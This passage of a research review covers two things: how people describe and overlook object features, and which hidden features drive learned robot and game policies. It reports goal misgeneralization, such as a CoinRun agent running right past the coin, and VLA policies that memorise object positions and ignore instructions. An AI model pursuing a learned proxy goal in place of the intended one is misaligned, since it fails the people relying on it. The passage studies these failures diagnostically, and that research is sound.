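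*h*(*y* | *I*) = *r*(*y* | *z* = 1, *I*) × *v*(*z* = 1 | *I*) + *r*(*y* | *z* = 0, *I*) × *v*(*z* = 0 | *I*)

As an invented example, suppose the network is 95% sure that a banana is yellow, and that people mention the color of a yellow banana 10% of the time and never call other bananas yellow. Then *h* is 0.095, which matches the captions, while *v* stays at 0.95. A network with a single output would have to output 0.095 and would seem barely able to detect yellow.

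The network was trained only on captions, never on the true value of *z*, yet the separation partly worked. On the 73 kinds of object with full labels, average precision rose from 63.7 for an ordinary classifier to 66.8 for *v*. A network trained on the true labels reached 76.3, so training on captions still loses a good deal of information. Predictions of people's words also improved more when *r* could depend on the image (from 34.0 to 36.3) than when each word had a fixed rate of omission (to 34.3). Whether people mention an object therefore depends partly on the scene. They tend to leave out the fence at a soccer match but mention the fence between a bear and a person.

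### Is an unusual colour enough to get a mention?

In *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015) varied only how typical an object's colour was, because photographs differ in many ways. A speaker saw six pictured objects, one of them in a frame, and described the framed one so that a partner could find it. All six were different kinds of thing, so naming the object, as in "the tomato", was always enough to identify it. In the second of two experiments, 31 Dutch speakers mentioned the colour in 75.3% of descriptions when it was atypical for the object and in 14.3% when it was typical.

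In the first experiment, the less typical an object's colour was, the more often speakers mentioned it. Other people had rated how typical each colour was on a scale from 0 to 100, with a blue pepper near the bottom, a yellow apple in the middle and a red tomato near the top. Across 42 coloured objects, the correlation between this rating and the share of speakers who mentioned the colour was −0.86. Westerbeek and colleagues also ran an algorithm that uses only brightness and contrast to estimate how much an object stands out. Its scores were unrelated to typicality, so speakers mentioned the pepper's colour because they know what colour peppers usually are, not because blue is visually striking.

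*How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?* (2016) cites earlier findings that people tend to add an unnecessary colour word when describing something like a blue cup, which could have been any colour, but not a yellow banana. A mug has no typical colour either, so people would probably say "the red mug" even if there were only one mug on the table. Hearing "red" in a correction is therefore weak evidence that the speaker has considered colour as the cause of the failure.

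The experiments can't show how often people would have mentioned position, because Westerbeek and colleagues told speakers that location would be useless. The partner saw the objects in a different arrangement. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that people writing captions tend to omit spatial words such as "left of", along with counts and words for temporal order, unless someone asks for them. It predicts that describers will avoid spatial language for two equally large and movable objects unless they have another reason to use it.

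Two mugs on a table fit that description. The robot that always reaches for the mug on the left is therefore driven by the kind of information people leave out by default. The same omission probably affects the policy if it starts from a vision-language model trained on captions.

However, failures could change what people say. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people do mention what they expected when it fails to happen, as in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break". A person who sees the robot bring the wrong mug expected a different colour, so the surprise encourages them to talk about colour. They had no expectation about left and right.

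### Things people don't notice

An experimenter who only collects descriptions can't tell whether people failed to see something or saw it and left it out. In inattentional blindness, people who are busy with a task fail to report an unexpected object in plain view. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, asked people to judge which arm of a cross, shown for a fifth of a second, was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared off to one side at the same time as the cross, and 28.6% of people then said they had noticed nothing unusual.

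Some of these people appear to have known which side the line was on, although the usual interpretation is that they did not see it. Nartker and colleagues told them that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had just denied noticing anything, 63.6% chose the correct side, where guessing would give 50%. If each of them either knew the side or guessed, about 27% knew.

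People also seem to say "no" when they are unsure. In a later experiment, Nartker and colleagues asked the same question of some people who had seen no extra object. Only 7% of them said they had noticed one, compared with 71% of those who had actually seen it. Signal detection theory summarises a preference for one answer as

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution. With a hit rate of 0.71 and a corrected false alarm rate of 0.073, *c* comes to 0.45. A value of zero would mean no preference, and positive values mean that people lean towards "no". All of this holds for the group as a whole, since each person saw only one surprise.

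A specific question ("was the mug on the left or the right?") may thus help someone repairing a policy recover information that an open question doesn't, but only if the person asking already suspects that position matters. People should also miss less in recorded robot runs than when a cross disappears after a fifth of a second, because they can watch a recording again. But replaying a video doesn't by itself tell them where to look, and people can overlook even things relevant to their task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a study in which participants judged from photographs whether a road was safe to drive on, and 10% failed to report a child running towards the road.

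### What do experts name?

Rosch and colleagues suspected that the basic level depends partly on expertise. *Object Categories and Expertise* (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991) tested this with dog experts and bird experts. Each group served as novices on the other's topic, so a difference between topics couldn't simply be a difference between people.

Like Rosch's students, the experts added few new attributes below the basic level in the subject they didn't know well. In their own subject, they added about as many for "robin" or "beagle" as for "bird" or "dog". They also used specific names more often when naming pictures, and the bird experts did so more consistently than the dog experts. Both groups confirmed specific names about as quickly as basic ones.

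We should expect this if the basic level depends on which features people know. Under the category utility formula, someone who can't tell a robin's features from a sparrow's gains nothing from the word "robin", but a birdwatcher can use it to predict the bird's song, nest and season.

Johnson and Mervis (1997), in *Effects of Varying Levels of Expertise on the Basic Level of Categorization*, compared songbird experts with different amounts of knowledge. As expertise increased, more specific categories came to work like basic ones, and for the most advanced experts this extended one level further down. The ordinary basic level kept its advantages. An expert therefore has several levels available, so a listener can't infer from the word "bird" that the speaker didn't notice the species.

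Expertise can change what people group together as well as add finer levels, so an expert's correction may differ from a novice's in more than precision. Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997), in *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, asked taxonomists, landscape workers and park maintenance workers to sort trees. The taxonomists and maintenance workers both relied on the form of the tree but weighted its features differently. The landscapers sorted trees by their uses in a landscape.

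All of these people knew trees well, and more knowledge would not obviously make a landscaper's groups match a taxonomist's, because their jobs differ. Brown's suggestion that names group things by how people use them seems to apply to experts as much as to families with dogs. So if a taxonomist and a landscaper both corrected a tree-pruning robot, they might group the same failures differently, and neither grouping would necessarily match the policy's.

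The same study gives a reason to be careful about using sorting to measure how people think. When asked which other trees were likely to share some property, the taxonomists and maintenance workers reasoned in line with how they had sorted the trees, but not the landscapers, who could use one set of categories to organise trees and another to make predictions about them. It would be useful to know which set people use when they explain a robot's failure, because a correction depends on predicting what the robot will do next.

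### Surface and deep categories

Experts sometimes ignore visible features altogether. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave eight advanced physics PhD students and eight undergraduates 24 mechanics problems to sort by how they would solve them. The undergraduates put inclined-plane problems together and spring problems together. The PhD students grouped problems by physical principle, such as conservation of energy, so a spring problem and an inclined-plane problem could end up in the same group.

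Both groups made about the same number of piles, so the experts were not just drawing finer distinctions. A follow-up with only a few participants used problems that varied the visible objects independently of the principles, so that problems with the same objects could need different laws. Like swapping the mugs, this separates two ways of grouping that are hard to tell apart in ordinary examples.

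Understanding a task doesn't guarantee that a person understands how a policy performs it. Experts know better which features *ought* to matter, but a shortcut often consists of a surface feature, such as the camera's viewpoint, that an expert has learned to disregard. If a network solved physics problems by reacting to the drawing of an inclined plane, the undergraduates' piles would describe its behavior better than the PhD students' would. Nobody seems to have tested whether novices are better at diagnosing policies, and one sorting study isn't enough to conclude that they are.

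### What do experts overlook?

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. People without medical training also searched the scans, and none of them noticed the gorilla.

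The radiologists found far more nodules than the untrained observers and, if anything, slightly more gorillas, so expertise did not make them worse. The experiment shows that skill at finding one thing gives little protection against missing another, even when that other thing is large and close to where the expert is searching.

Experts notice less than novices under some conditions. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. One print in the sixth pair contained a gorilla. For half of the participants, it was a centimetre tall and near the edge of the print. For the others, it filled almost the whole print and looked like ridges thickened by extra pressure.

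| | Analysts who noticed it | Novices who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Small gorilla near the edge | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Large gorilla made of thickened ridges | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Only the difference in the second row is statistically significant (*p* = 0.022). The analysts weren't rushing, since they spent an average of 108 seconds on that pair compared with the novices' 55. They were also much better at the task itself, getting 93% correct over all six pairs against the novices' 69%. Robson and Tangen attribute the result to training. Analysts learn to ignore variation in pressure because it differs from one print to the next and doesn't indicate whose finger it was, and the large gorilla consisted almost entirely of such variation.

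The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The difference disappears if we count only people who mentioned the gorilla while looking at the prints, rather than in answer to later questions. The analysts were also about twenty years older on average, and inattentional blindness can increase with age. Age alone would predict the same pattern for the small gorilla, but the analysts did slightly better on that one.

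A warehouse worker who has learned to ignore reflections on plastic wrap might be in the same position as the analysts. If a picking robot has come to depend on those reflections, the worker's experience would draw their attention away from what the robot uses. This example extrapolates from ink to plastic, but the same reasoning applies because people learn what to ignore when they learn a task, and training doesn't guarantee that a policy will ignore the same things.

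Expertise can also be specific to one kind of target within the same image. *The Effect of Expertise on Eye Movement Behaviour in Medical Image Perception* (2013) compared radiologists, radiographers and untrained people on videos of CT scans. Radiologists were right about hard-to-see enlarged lymph nodes 84% of the time, while the other two groups performed at chance. Radiographers did as well as radiologists on more conspicuous abnormalities, at about 75%.

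Noticing one abnormality in an image can also make a radiologist less likely to notice others, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024). People debugging a policy may likewise stop looking once they see a plausible cause. In the mug robot's failed run, the wrong colour is easy to see and is a plausible cause.

Asking experts how they do their own job doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Systematic viewing in radiology* (2015) reports that most radiologists and medical students say they view images in a fixed order, but recordings of their eye movements don't show one. It suggests that strategies become automatic with practice and therefore hard to describe. Even a surgeon whose stitches are excellent may therefore give an incomplete account of which cues matter in a stitch, and a concept bottleneck based on that account would lack the missing concepts.

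### Knowing the task and knowing the policy

All of these experts knew a domain, such as birds, trees, mechanics or scans. Someone can also become an expert in how one particular policy behaves. The owner of the mug robot may know nothing special about crockery but have learned, after watching the robot fail for a year, that it does badly whenever the table has been rearranged. An engineer who assembled the training data might know that the red mug was always on the left, and guess the shortcut without ever seeing the robot fail. A potter knows about mugs but has neither the owner's experience with the robot nor the engineer's knowledge of the training data.

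None of the experiments above varies how well people know a policy, and no study seems to compare long-term users of a robot policy with newcomers to the same policy by asking both to name the feature behind its failures. Some research comes close. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people without a background in AI describe how a game-playing agent makes its choices, but the participants had only a short experiment to learn from, while bird experts have years of practice. Chess grandmasters have also learned new ideas from a chess program, but those ideas were about playing well, not about what makes a faulty policy fail.

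The expertise studies suggest a design for such an experiment. Researchers could train a policy with a known shortcut and recruit people who know the task, the policy, both or neither. Following Chi and colleagues, they could then ask everyone to sort recordings of failures in which the visible objects and the true driver vary independently. If knowing the policy matters in the way that knowing physics does, people who know it should group failures by driver, even when the objects look nothing alike.

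Such knowledge would also require the right kind of experience. Dog experts see many breeds and can find out which is which. The owner of the mug robot could watch it for years and learn little if the red mug always stood on the left.

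## What features have been found to drive learned policies?

To test whether people can identify the feature that drives a policy, researchers need a policy for which that feature is already known. Only a few such policies exist. One of the clearest examples comes from Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that slide up and down.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

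Delfosse and colleagues trained agents to play Pong against the game's built-in opponent. Their bottleneck agents list the objects on the screen, compute relations between them, such as distance and speed, and use these relations to choose a move. A small neural network learns to make the choice. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, so anyone can read which comparisons led to a particular move.

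The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and mostly ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. The correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle is above 99%, so an agent that copies the opponent is nearly always in the right place. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle easier to track reliably.

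Ordinary agents, which learn from the screen's pixels, also depended on the opponent, although a common diagnostic called an importance map did not reveal the problem. Such a map marks the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. In these agents' case, the maps marked the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play.

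So the agents needed to see the opponent. The pixel-based agents may still have made some use of the ball, because a network that combines the two could also fail when either one disappears. If so, the importance maps were accurate but incomplete, since they show what matters to the network but not how the network uses it. A better test of whether an agent follows the opponent's paddle is to keep the paddle visible but stop it from moving after it returns the ball, which breaks the correlation between paddle and ball without removing anything from the screen. The researchers also ran this test, and they took the two tests together as evidence against trusting importance maps.

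Deleting the opponent from the bottleneck agent's list of objects repaired the agent. It could then play both the normal game and the version with an invisible opponent, by hitting steep shots that are hard to return.

The repair worked because the researchers already knew what to delete. They supplied all the guidance themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether a typical player would have thought of the opponent's paddle. They also read the positions of objects from the game's memory instead of detecting them in the image, so the list of objects was nearly perfect. When they simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, agents that used a neural network instead of the tree still learned comparable policies in every game but one. But this simulation tested learning, and a robot's owner could delete an object from the policy's input only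 if the policy took a list of objects as input.

### Running to the right

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level. When they later moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles competently.

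This behavior fits both "it runs to the right" and "it runs to the wall at the end." To test which description is right, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, which supports "it runs to the right."

The training method also uses a second network, called the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and showing or hiding the coin did not discernibly change them. An engineer who examined the critic to find out the policy's goal would therefore have wrongly concluded that it was the wall.

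Other experiments in the same study separated different pairs of features:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner after the cheese had moved.
- An agent trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time (out of 102 runs), so colour mattered more than shape.
- An agent that earned rewards for opening chests trained with too few keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, though it needed only half.

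More varied training can prevent this. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins throughout the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. But there is no general rule for how much variation is enough. The maze agent kept using location until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large part of the maze.

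Success rates can make such a policy look better than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the right still collected 59% of randomly placed coins, mostly because they were on its way. A baseline agent collected 55.5%, and the small difference could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### Where do robots reach when the object has moved?

Robot policies can have similar problems. LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark for VLAs, has four suites of ten tasks, such as putting a bottle in a basket. Many policies succeed more than 90% of the time, but the test scenes are almost the same as the training scenes, so these scores can't distinguish a policy that finds the bottle from one that reaches for its usual place.

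In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The models' average success rate fell by 62 percentage points when the camera moved and by 60 when the arm started in a different pose. It fell by only 25 points when the researchers reworded the instruction and by 23 when they changed the texture of the table and background.

The small effect of rewording could mean that the models understood the new wording or that they weren't using the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter VLA, did about as well on one of the suites as it had with the instruction. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, with both in the scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the models still tended to pick up the original object.

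For five models, adding objects to the scene had little effect on success, but moving the target greatly reduced it. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions. This doesn't quite follow, because a policy could detect that the target has moved and still fail to make the unfamiliar movement needed to reach it. Telling these explanations apart also requires knowing where the arm went.

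In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that a robot arm's policy relied on the target's usual position. When they moved the target slightly, the arm headed for its old location. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood, and when they put a can of soup there, it grasped the soup. Replacing the instruction with nonsense such as "xxx" left the movement nearly unchanged. The paper describes example runs without counting how often each behavior occurred, but these runs support the positional explanation much more directly than a drop in success does.

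Zhou and colleagues also measured how far they could move an object before the policies failed. OpenVLA and π0 (a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence) never succeeded when the object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units. π0's successor, π0.5, sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units. On one suite, π0.5 had a success rate of 0.38 when positions changed, compared with zero for the other two models.

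Models have since improved. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a new model scored 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus in October 2026, compared with 85.7% for π0.5. But an overall score can hide a policy's reliance on position, since π0.5 did poorly when Zhou and colleagues changed only positions. *ΔWAM* also reports that its method doesn't by itself solve the problems caused by changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of the scene.

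In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues also blacked out the main camera. Three models that had a second camera on the robot's wrist still succeeded in 43 to 67% of runs, but with both cameras black, success was almost zero. A person standing beside the table sees roughly what the main camera sees, so they may describe a cue the policy doesn't need and miss one that is visible only from the wrist.

### How do datasets create these drivers?

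Policies can learn shortcuts from how researchers combine datasets. Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot datasets from many labs, to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in a different part of the collection. Each part has its own tasks, backgrounds and camera positions, so a policy can almost infer the task from the scene's appearance alone.

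They also worked out how strong such a correlation should be in a simple case. Suppose that two labs contribute equally to a dataset, and that no object position or viewpoint occurs at both. Within each lab, position and viewpoint are independent. The viewpoint then reveals which lab recorded the run, which is one bit of information about the object's position. To get a measure between 0 and 1, Xing and colleagues divide this bit by the average entropy of the two factors, which gives

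Ī = 4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* is the total entropy, in bits, of the positions and viewpoints within the two labs. If each lab uses a single position and a single viewpoint, *C* is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint predicts the position perfectly. If each lab uses four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints, *C* is 8 and Ī is only 1/3. The viewpoint still gives away the lab, but a policy needs to know much more than that to reach the object.

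This holds only if the factors stay independent within each lab. In one experiment, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave every task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations fell to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a task.

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a policy that controls a real robot, on demonstrations with two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. The fine-tuned policy chose its task from the camera's viewpoint, and it succeeded in only 20% of cases when they swapped the viewpoints. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, the policy stopped choosing its task by viewpoint and its success rate rose to 75%, even though each of the first two objects still appeared from only one viewpoint in the training data.

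The researchers knew which correlation to break because they had created it. They acknowledge that they haven't identified which shortcuts policies learn from the full collection.

### Putting one task's activations into another

All of these experiments change what the policy sees, whereas Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) changed its internal processing in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They studied five VLAs in more than 420,000 runs, most of them simulated, to find out whether a policy represents a task as something like "pick up the cup" or as a movement towards a place.

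Several of these VLAs have two parts. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and an "action expert" generates the movements. The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the policy on task A and record the activations of chosen layers at every time step.
2. Start task B, with its own scene and usually its own instruction.
3. At every time step *t*, replace the activations *H* in the chosen layers with the recorded ones (*H*ᴮₜ ← *H*ᴬₜ), and let the rest of the network run normally.

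If the recorded activations encoded "pick up the cup", the policy might look for a cup in the new scene. If they encode a movement, the arm should move to where it moved in task A, whatever is there now.

After the injection, the arm controlled by π0.5 followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Grant and colleagues call what they injected a "coordinate-bound motor program", meaning a movement tied to particular places in the workspace. The effect was much weaker in SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters (52.1%), and in GR00T N1.5, a model designed for humanoid robots (57.0%).

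These percentages depend on how one counts. To decide which task an injected run resembles, the researchers compute the cosine similarity between its actions and the normal actions for each task. The difference is

Δₜ = cos(injected action, action in A) − cos(injected action, action in B)

A step counts as a tie if Δₜ is between −0.05 and 0.05. The main override rate excludes ties, and a second rate is the share of all steps where Δₜ is above zero.

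| Model | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Ties hardly matter for π0.5, where they make up 0.3% of steps, and the method used for SmolVLA doesn't produce any. For X-VLA, 60% of steps were ties, so its 99.8% describes only the other 40%. The second column isn't fully comparable with the first, because for X-VLA and GR00T it uses the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the commanded actions. This probably explains most of the drop for GR00T, which had few ties. With commanded actions, X-VLA's rate including ties is 39.5%. The result is robust for π0.5 and fairly strong for OpenVLA-OFT, but the other three models don't clearly show it.

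### What does the injection establish?

Grant and colleagues tested whether disrupting a network badly enough could make it fall back on some familiar movement by replacing the recorded activations with random vectors of the same size. Of 50 runs, 22% resembled task A, 42% resembled task B and 36% were ambiguous. In a repeat with 200 runs, the override rate was 45.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the content of the recording matters.

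But this control can't rule out a simpler explanation for the π0.5 result. The researchers injected activations into the last two of the expert's eighteen layers, where little of the network remains to process the new scene. They report that in simulation, if they also reuse the random noise from which the model starts generating an action, the injected policy reproduces the recorded action exactly. The method therefore comes close to playing back a recorded movement. Playback would go to the old place however the policy originally chose it, and a random vector would fail because it isn't a recording.

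The experiment shows that the last layers of π0.5 hold something close to a finished movement, rather than a description of a target the policy has yet to find. It doesn't show what the policy used to compute the movement. In the original run, the policy could have used the position of the cup in the camera image.

A weaker injection is more informative, because it leaves some of the current scene's influence in place. Grant and colleagues mixed the recorded and current activations in different proportions, with 35 runs for each:

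| Share of recorded activations | Runs that resembled task A | Runs that completed task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 34 |
| 25% | 4 | 19 |
| 50% | 34 | 3 |
| 75% | 35 | 5 |
| 100% | 35 | 4 |

The recording already dominated when the mixture was equal. This is more than would be expected from simple playback, though it still concerns the stage when the movement is nearly complete.

The override rate is also a loose measure of whether the arm follows a path. Shuffling the recorded time steps in one experiment lowered the rate only from 100% to 87%, although a shuffled recording can't trace the original path. The researchers therefore also compared the shapes of whole paths. By this measure, 91% of runs in one suite and 86% in another were closer to task A, compared with only 46% of runs in the suite of long tasks. That last figure comes from just 24 runs, which injection often cut short.

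Even if the arm does return to the same place, it may be moving relative to a landmark in the scene rather than to absolute coordinates. Grant and colleagues point out that shifting the entire simulated world would distinguish these possibilities, but they did not try it. In simulation, π0.5 also outputs small changes in position, so repeating the same steps from the same starting pose would lead to the same place without any representation of coordinates.

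### The real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the injection on a real robot arm, with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. The model normally succeeded in 76% of runs. They used two of the tasks, stacking a grey block on a blue one and putting a soft toy in a bowl.

With the block-stacking activations injected while the instruction asked for the toy, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 runs. With the toy activations injected while the instruction asked for block stacking, it carried out the toy task in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, the arm first reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The arm never did the wrong task in 49 runs without injection, and did so once in 48 runs with random vectors.

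The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 runs, the injected arm went to the recorded coordinates and closed its gripper there, usually on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong colour order.

However, **without injection, the same arm followed the moved object.** The replayed activations were tied to a place, but the policy normally updates its movement when the object moves, at least over this distance. So the 50 runs are not evidence that this arm's everyday behavior depends on memorised coordinates. An owner who read only about the injected runs might record new demonstrations to fix a fault the robot doesn't have.

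Evidence about normal behavior has to come from runs without injection, and some of it suggests that position drives the policy. On one long LIBERO task, π0.5 failed on all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive set, but succeeded on 23 and 20 out of 25 in the neighbouring sets. Grant and colleagues also changed the object's name in the instruction without changing the scene, and found no significant difference in where the arm ended up. For one of the three suites, though, they had only 60 runs and a *p*-value of 0.067, so an effect there remains possible.

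Together with the LIBERO-PRO results, this makes it likely that object position drives some simulated policies. Whether it drives a particular robot's policy depends on the training data and on how far the object moves, and can only be determined by moving the object.

### When does the instruction matter?

The same model can rely heavily on language in one task suite and hardly at all in another. Grant and colleagues compared success with the correct instruction to success with no instruction. The image alone doesn't determine what to do in the "goal" suite, where all the tasks share a scene, but it can reveal the task in the "object" suite, where the objects on the table differ between tasks.

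| Model | Goal suite: correct instruction / none | Object suite: correct instruction / none |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6% / 5.8% | 91.0% / 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% / 12.0% | 100% / 96.0% |
| X-VLA | 94.0% / 10.0% | 100% / 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97.0% / 0% | 93.0% / 70.0% |

SmolVLA was an exception, as its success on the object suite fell from 89.2% to zero. The other models used the instruction mainly when they needed it, which also fits the blank-instruction result of Fei and colleagues.

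A policy can encode an instruction that has little effect on its movement. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs, even though probes on the late layers of every model could identify the type of prompt with more than 99% accuracy.

An intervention on the vision-language part of π0.5 shows that the goal can drive the policy. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added to the activations a single direction computed from runs with the real instruction in the same scene. The policy then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 when they added nothing and 6 when they added a random direction. This is better evidence about how the policy represents a task than the injections into the last layers provided, because the rest of the network still had to find the object and plan the movement. The test doesn't show whether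 the direction would also select that goal in a new scene.

### Does removing a single feature change anything?

Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on the models' activations. They selected features that were more active in tasks involving a concept, such as "open" or "bowl", and set each one to zero while the policies ran.

Removing a concept's features often had no effect on success. This was true of 28% of concept and task combinations for SmolVLA, 54% for π0.5, 59% for GR00T, 82% for X-VLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. But in most layers of the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T, at least 40% of removals cut success by 50 percentage points or more. In almost every layer of the other three models, fewer than 10% of removals had an effect that large.

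Removing a feature may have no measured effect for several reasons. The feature may accompany the action without driving it, or other features may carry the same information, which is how Grant and colleagues interpret the result. The removal may also have changed the arm's path without making the task fail. Measuring only success can miss such a change, but even a small one would make the feature a driver by definition. Removing groups of related features and measuring the path would help separate these explanations.

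One comparison bears directly on the mismatch between human categories and drivers. In the object suite, removing a feature that the researchers had selected for its link to a concept left π0.5's success at 93%. Removing one they had selected because it tracked the arm's movements cut success by 14 points. The feature with the more recognisable meaning was thus the less important one here, though this is a single comparison. (How well people can name such features at all is a separate question.)

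### Objects, relations, positions and timing

The drivers found so far fall into four rough groups:

| Group | Examples | How researchers tested them |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and their properties | the opponent's paddle in Pong; yellow in the maze; keys | hid the paddle; separated colour from shape; changed the number of keys |
| Relations | the difference in height between the paddles; the distance to a flag in a skiing game | read them from decision trees |
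| Positions and directions | the right-hand end of a level; the corner of a maze; an object's usual place; the camera's viewpoint | moved the coin, the cheese, the object or the camera |
| Timing | the early part of a movement; the order of planned actions | removed or averaged activations |

The groups overlap. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is an object, but the agent used the difference in height between that paddle and its own, which is a relation. Deleting the opponent's paddle also removed the relation, so the repair didn't depend on which description was right.

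Delfosse and colleagues found that without precomputed relations, such as the distance between two paddles, agents with decision trees did worse in six of nine games, while agents with neural networks did noticeably worse in only one. A neural network can compute that distance from the paddles' positions, so removing "distance to the opponent" from its list of concepts may change nothing if the opponent's position is still there.

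Relations between objects can also drive a policy well. The agent in the skiing game turned right when the left flag was more than 15 pixels away in the relevant direction, roughly as a person would.

The evidence that learned policies rely on particular features is strongest for position, with examples from games, simulated robots and a real robot arm. This is partly because position is easy to test. Moving a coin takes one line of code, whereas changing a relation between objects without changing any of their positions is usually impossible. People also tend to leave position out of their descriptions, so everyday corrections may be most likely to overlook the feature driving a policy when that feature is position.

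The evidence on timing is the weakest. When Grant and colleagues removed features from GR00T only during the early part of a run, success fell by 29.7 points, almost as much as when they removed them throughout (30.5 points). Removing them only in the middle or at the end lowered success by about 14 points. This shows when the policy is vulnerable, but it could be vulnerable early just because a bad start is hard to recover from.

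π0.5 plans 50 future actions at once. When the researchers passed its activations through SAEs that averaged over these 50 positions, its success rate was 3.3%, compared with 81.3% for SAEs that kept the positions separate. The policy seems to rely on information about when each planned action occurs. But in three other models, at least part of the damage from averaging came from the way the researchers wrote the result back into the network, and they did not report checking for this in π0.5. No experiment here changed only the timing of an event in the scene, as moving the coin changes only its position.

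Nearly all of these tests started from a guess that someone could put into words, such as "maybe it's following the other paddle". Researchers only hide, move or recolour things they have thought of, so the table probably overstates how often policies are driven by features that people can name.

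## How much of what a policy represents can be named in human terms?

Moving a coin or hiding a paddle tests a guess that somebody already has. Researchers can also start from the features inside a policy and check which of them match a human concept. The share that match ranges from about half to less than one in two hundred, depending on the study. Much of that spread arises because there are two ways to count the matches.

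Concept coverage is the share of a list of human concepts for which researchers find at least one matching feature. Feature coverage is the share of a network's features for which they find at least one matching concept:

concept coverage = concepts on the list that match some feature / all concepts on the list

feature coverage = features that match some concept on the list / all features

Suppose the mug robot's network has 1,000 features, and an engineer compares them with ten concepts, such as "red", "mug" and "gripper closed". If each concept matches exactly one feature, concept coverage is 100% and feature coverage is 1%. If 900 features match "red" and none match the other nine concepts, feature coverage is 90% and concept coverage is 10%.

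Someone who wants to adjust a policy by naming things needs high concept coverage, because otherwise many of their words will match no feature. To find out whether the words leave anything out, they need high feature coverage. Neither measure reflects how much a feature affects the robot's actions. Even if 999 of the mug robot's 1,000 features had good names, the unnamed one could still drive its actions.

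### Network Dissection and its limits

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures feature coverage in image classifiers. It compares the parts of each picture where a single unit is active with areas that people have outlined and labelled. The labels come from Broden, a collection of four image datasets with more than 1,190 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours and textures. A unit gets a name if its fit with some concept exceeds a threshold, and networks with more named units rank as more interpretable.

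Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that the names depend heavily on the pictures used to assign them. They used the method to label 123 neurons of one scene classifier twice, with two different parts of Broden, and 60 of the neurons got very different names. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with one set and "horse" with the other. The name from one set usually scored below the threshold on the other, which is evidence against the idea that such neurons respond to both things. All 123 neurons got a name both times, so counting named neurons would not have revealed the problem.

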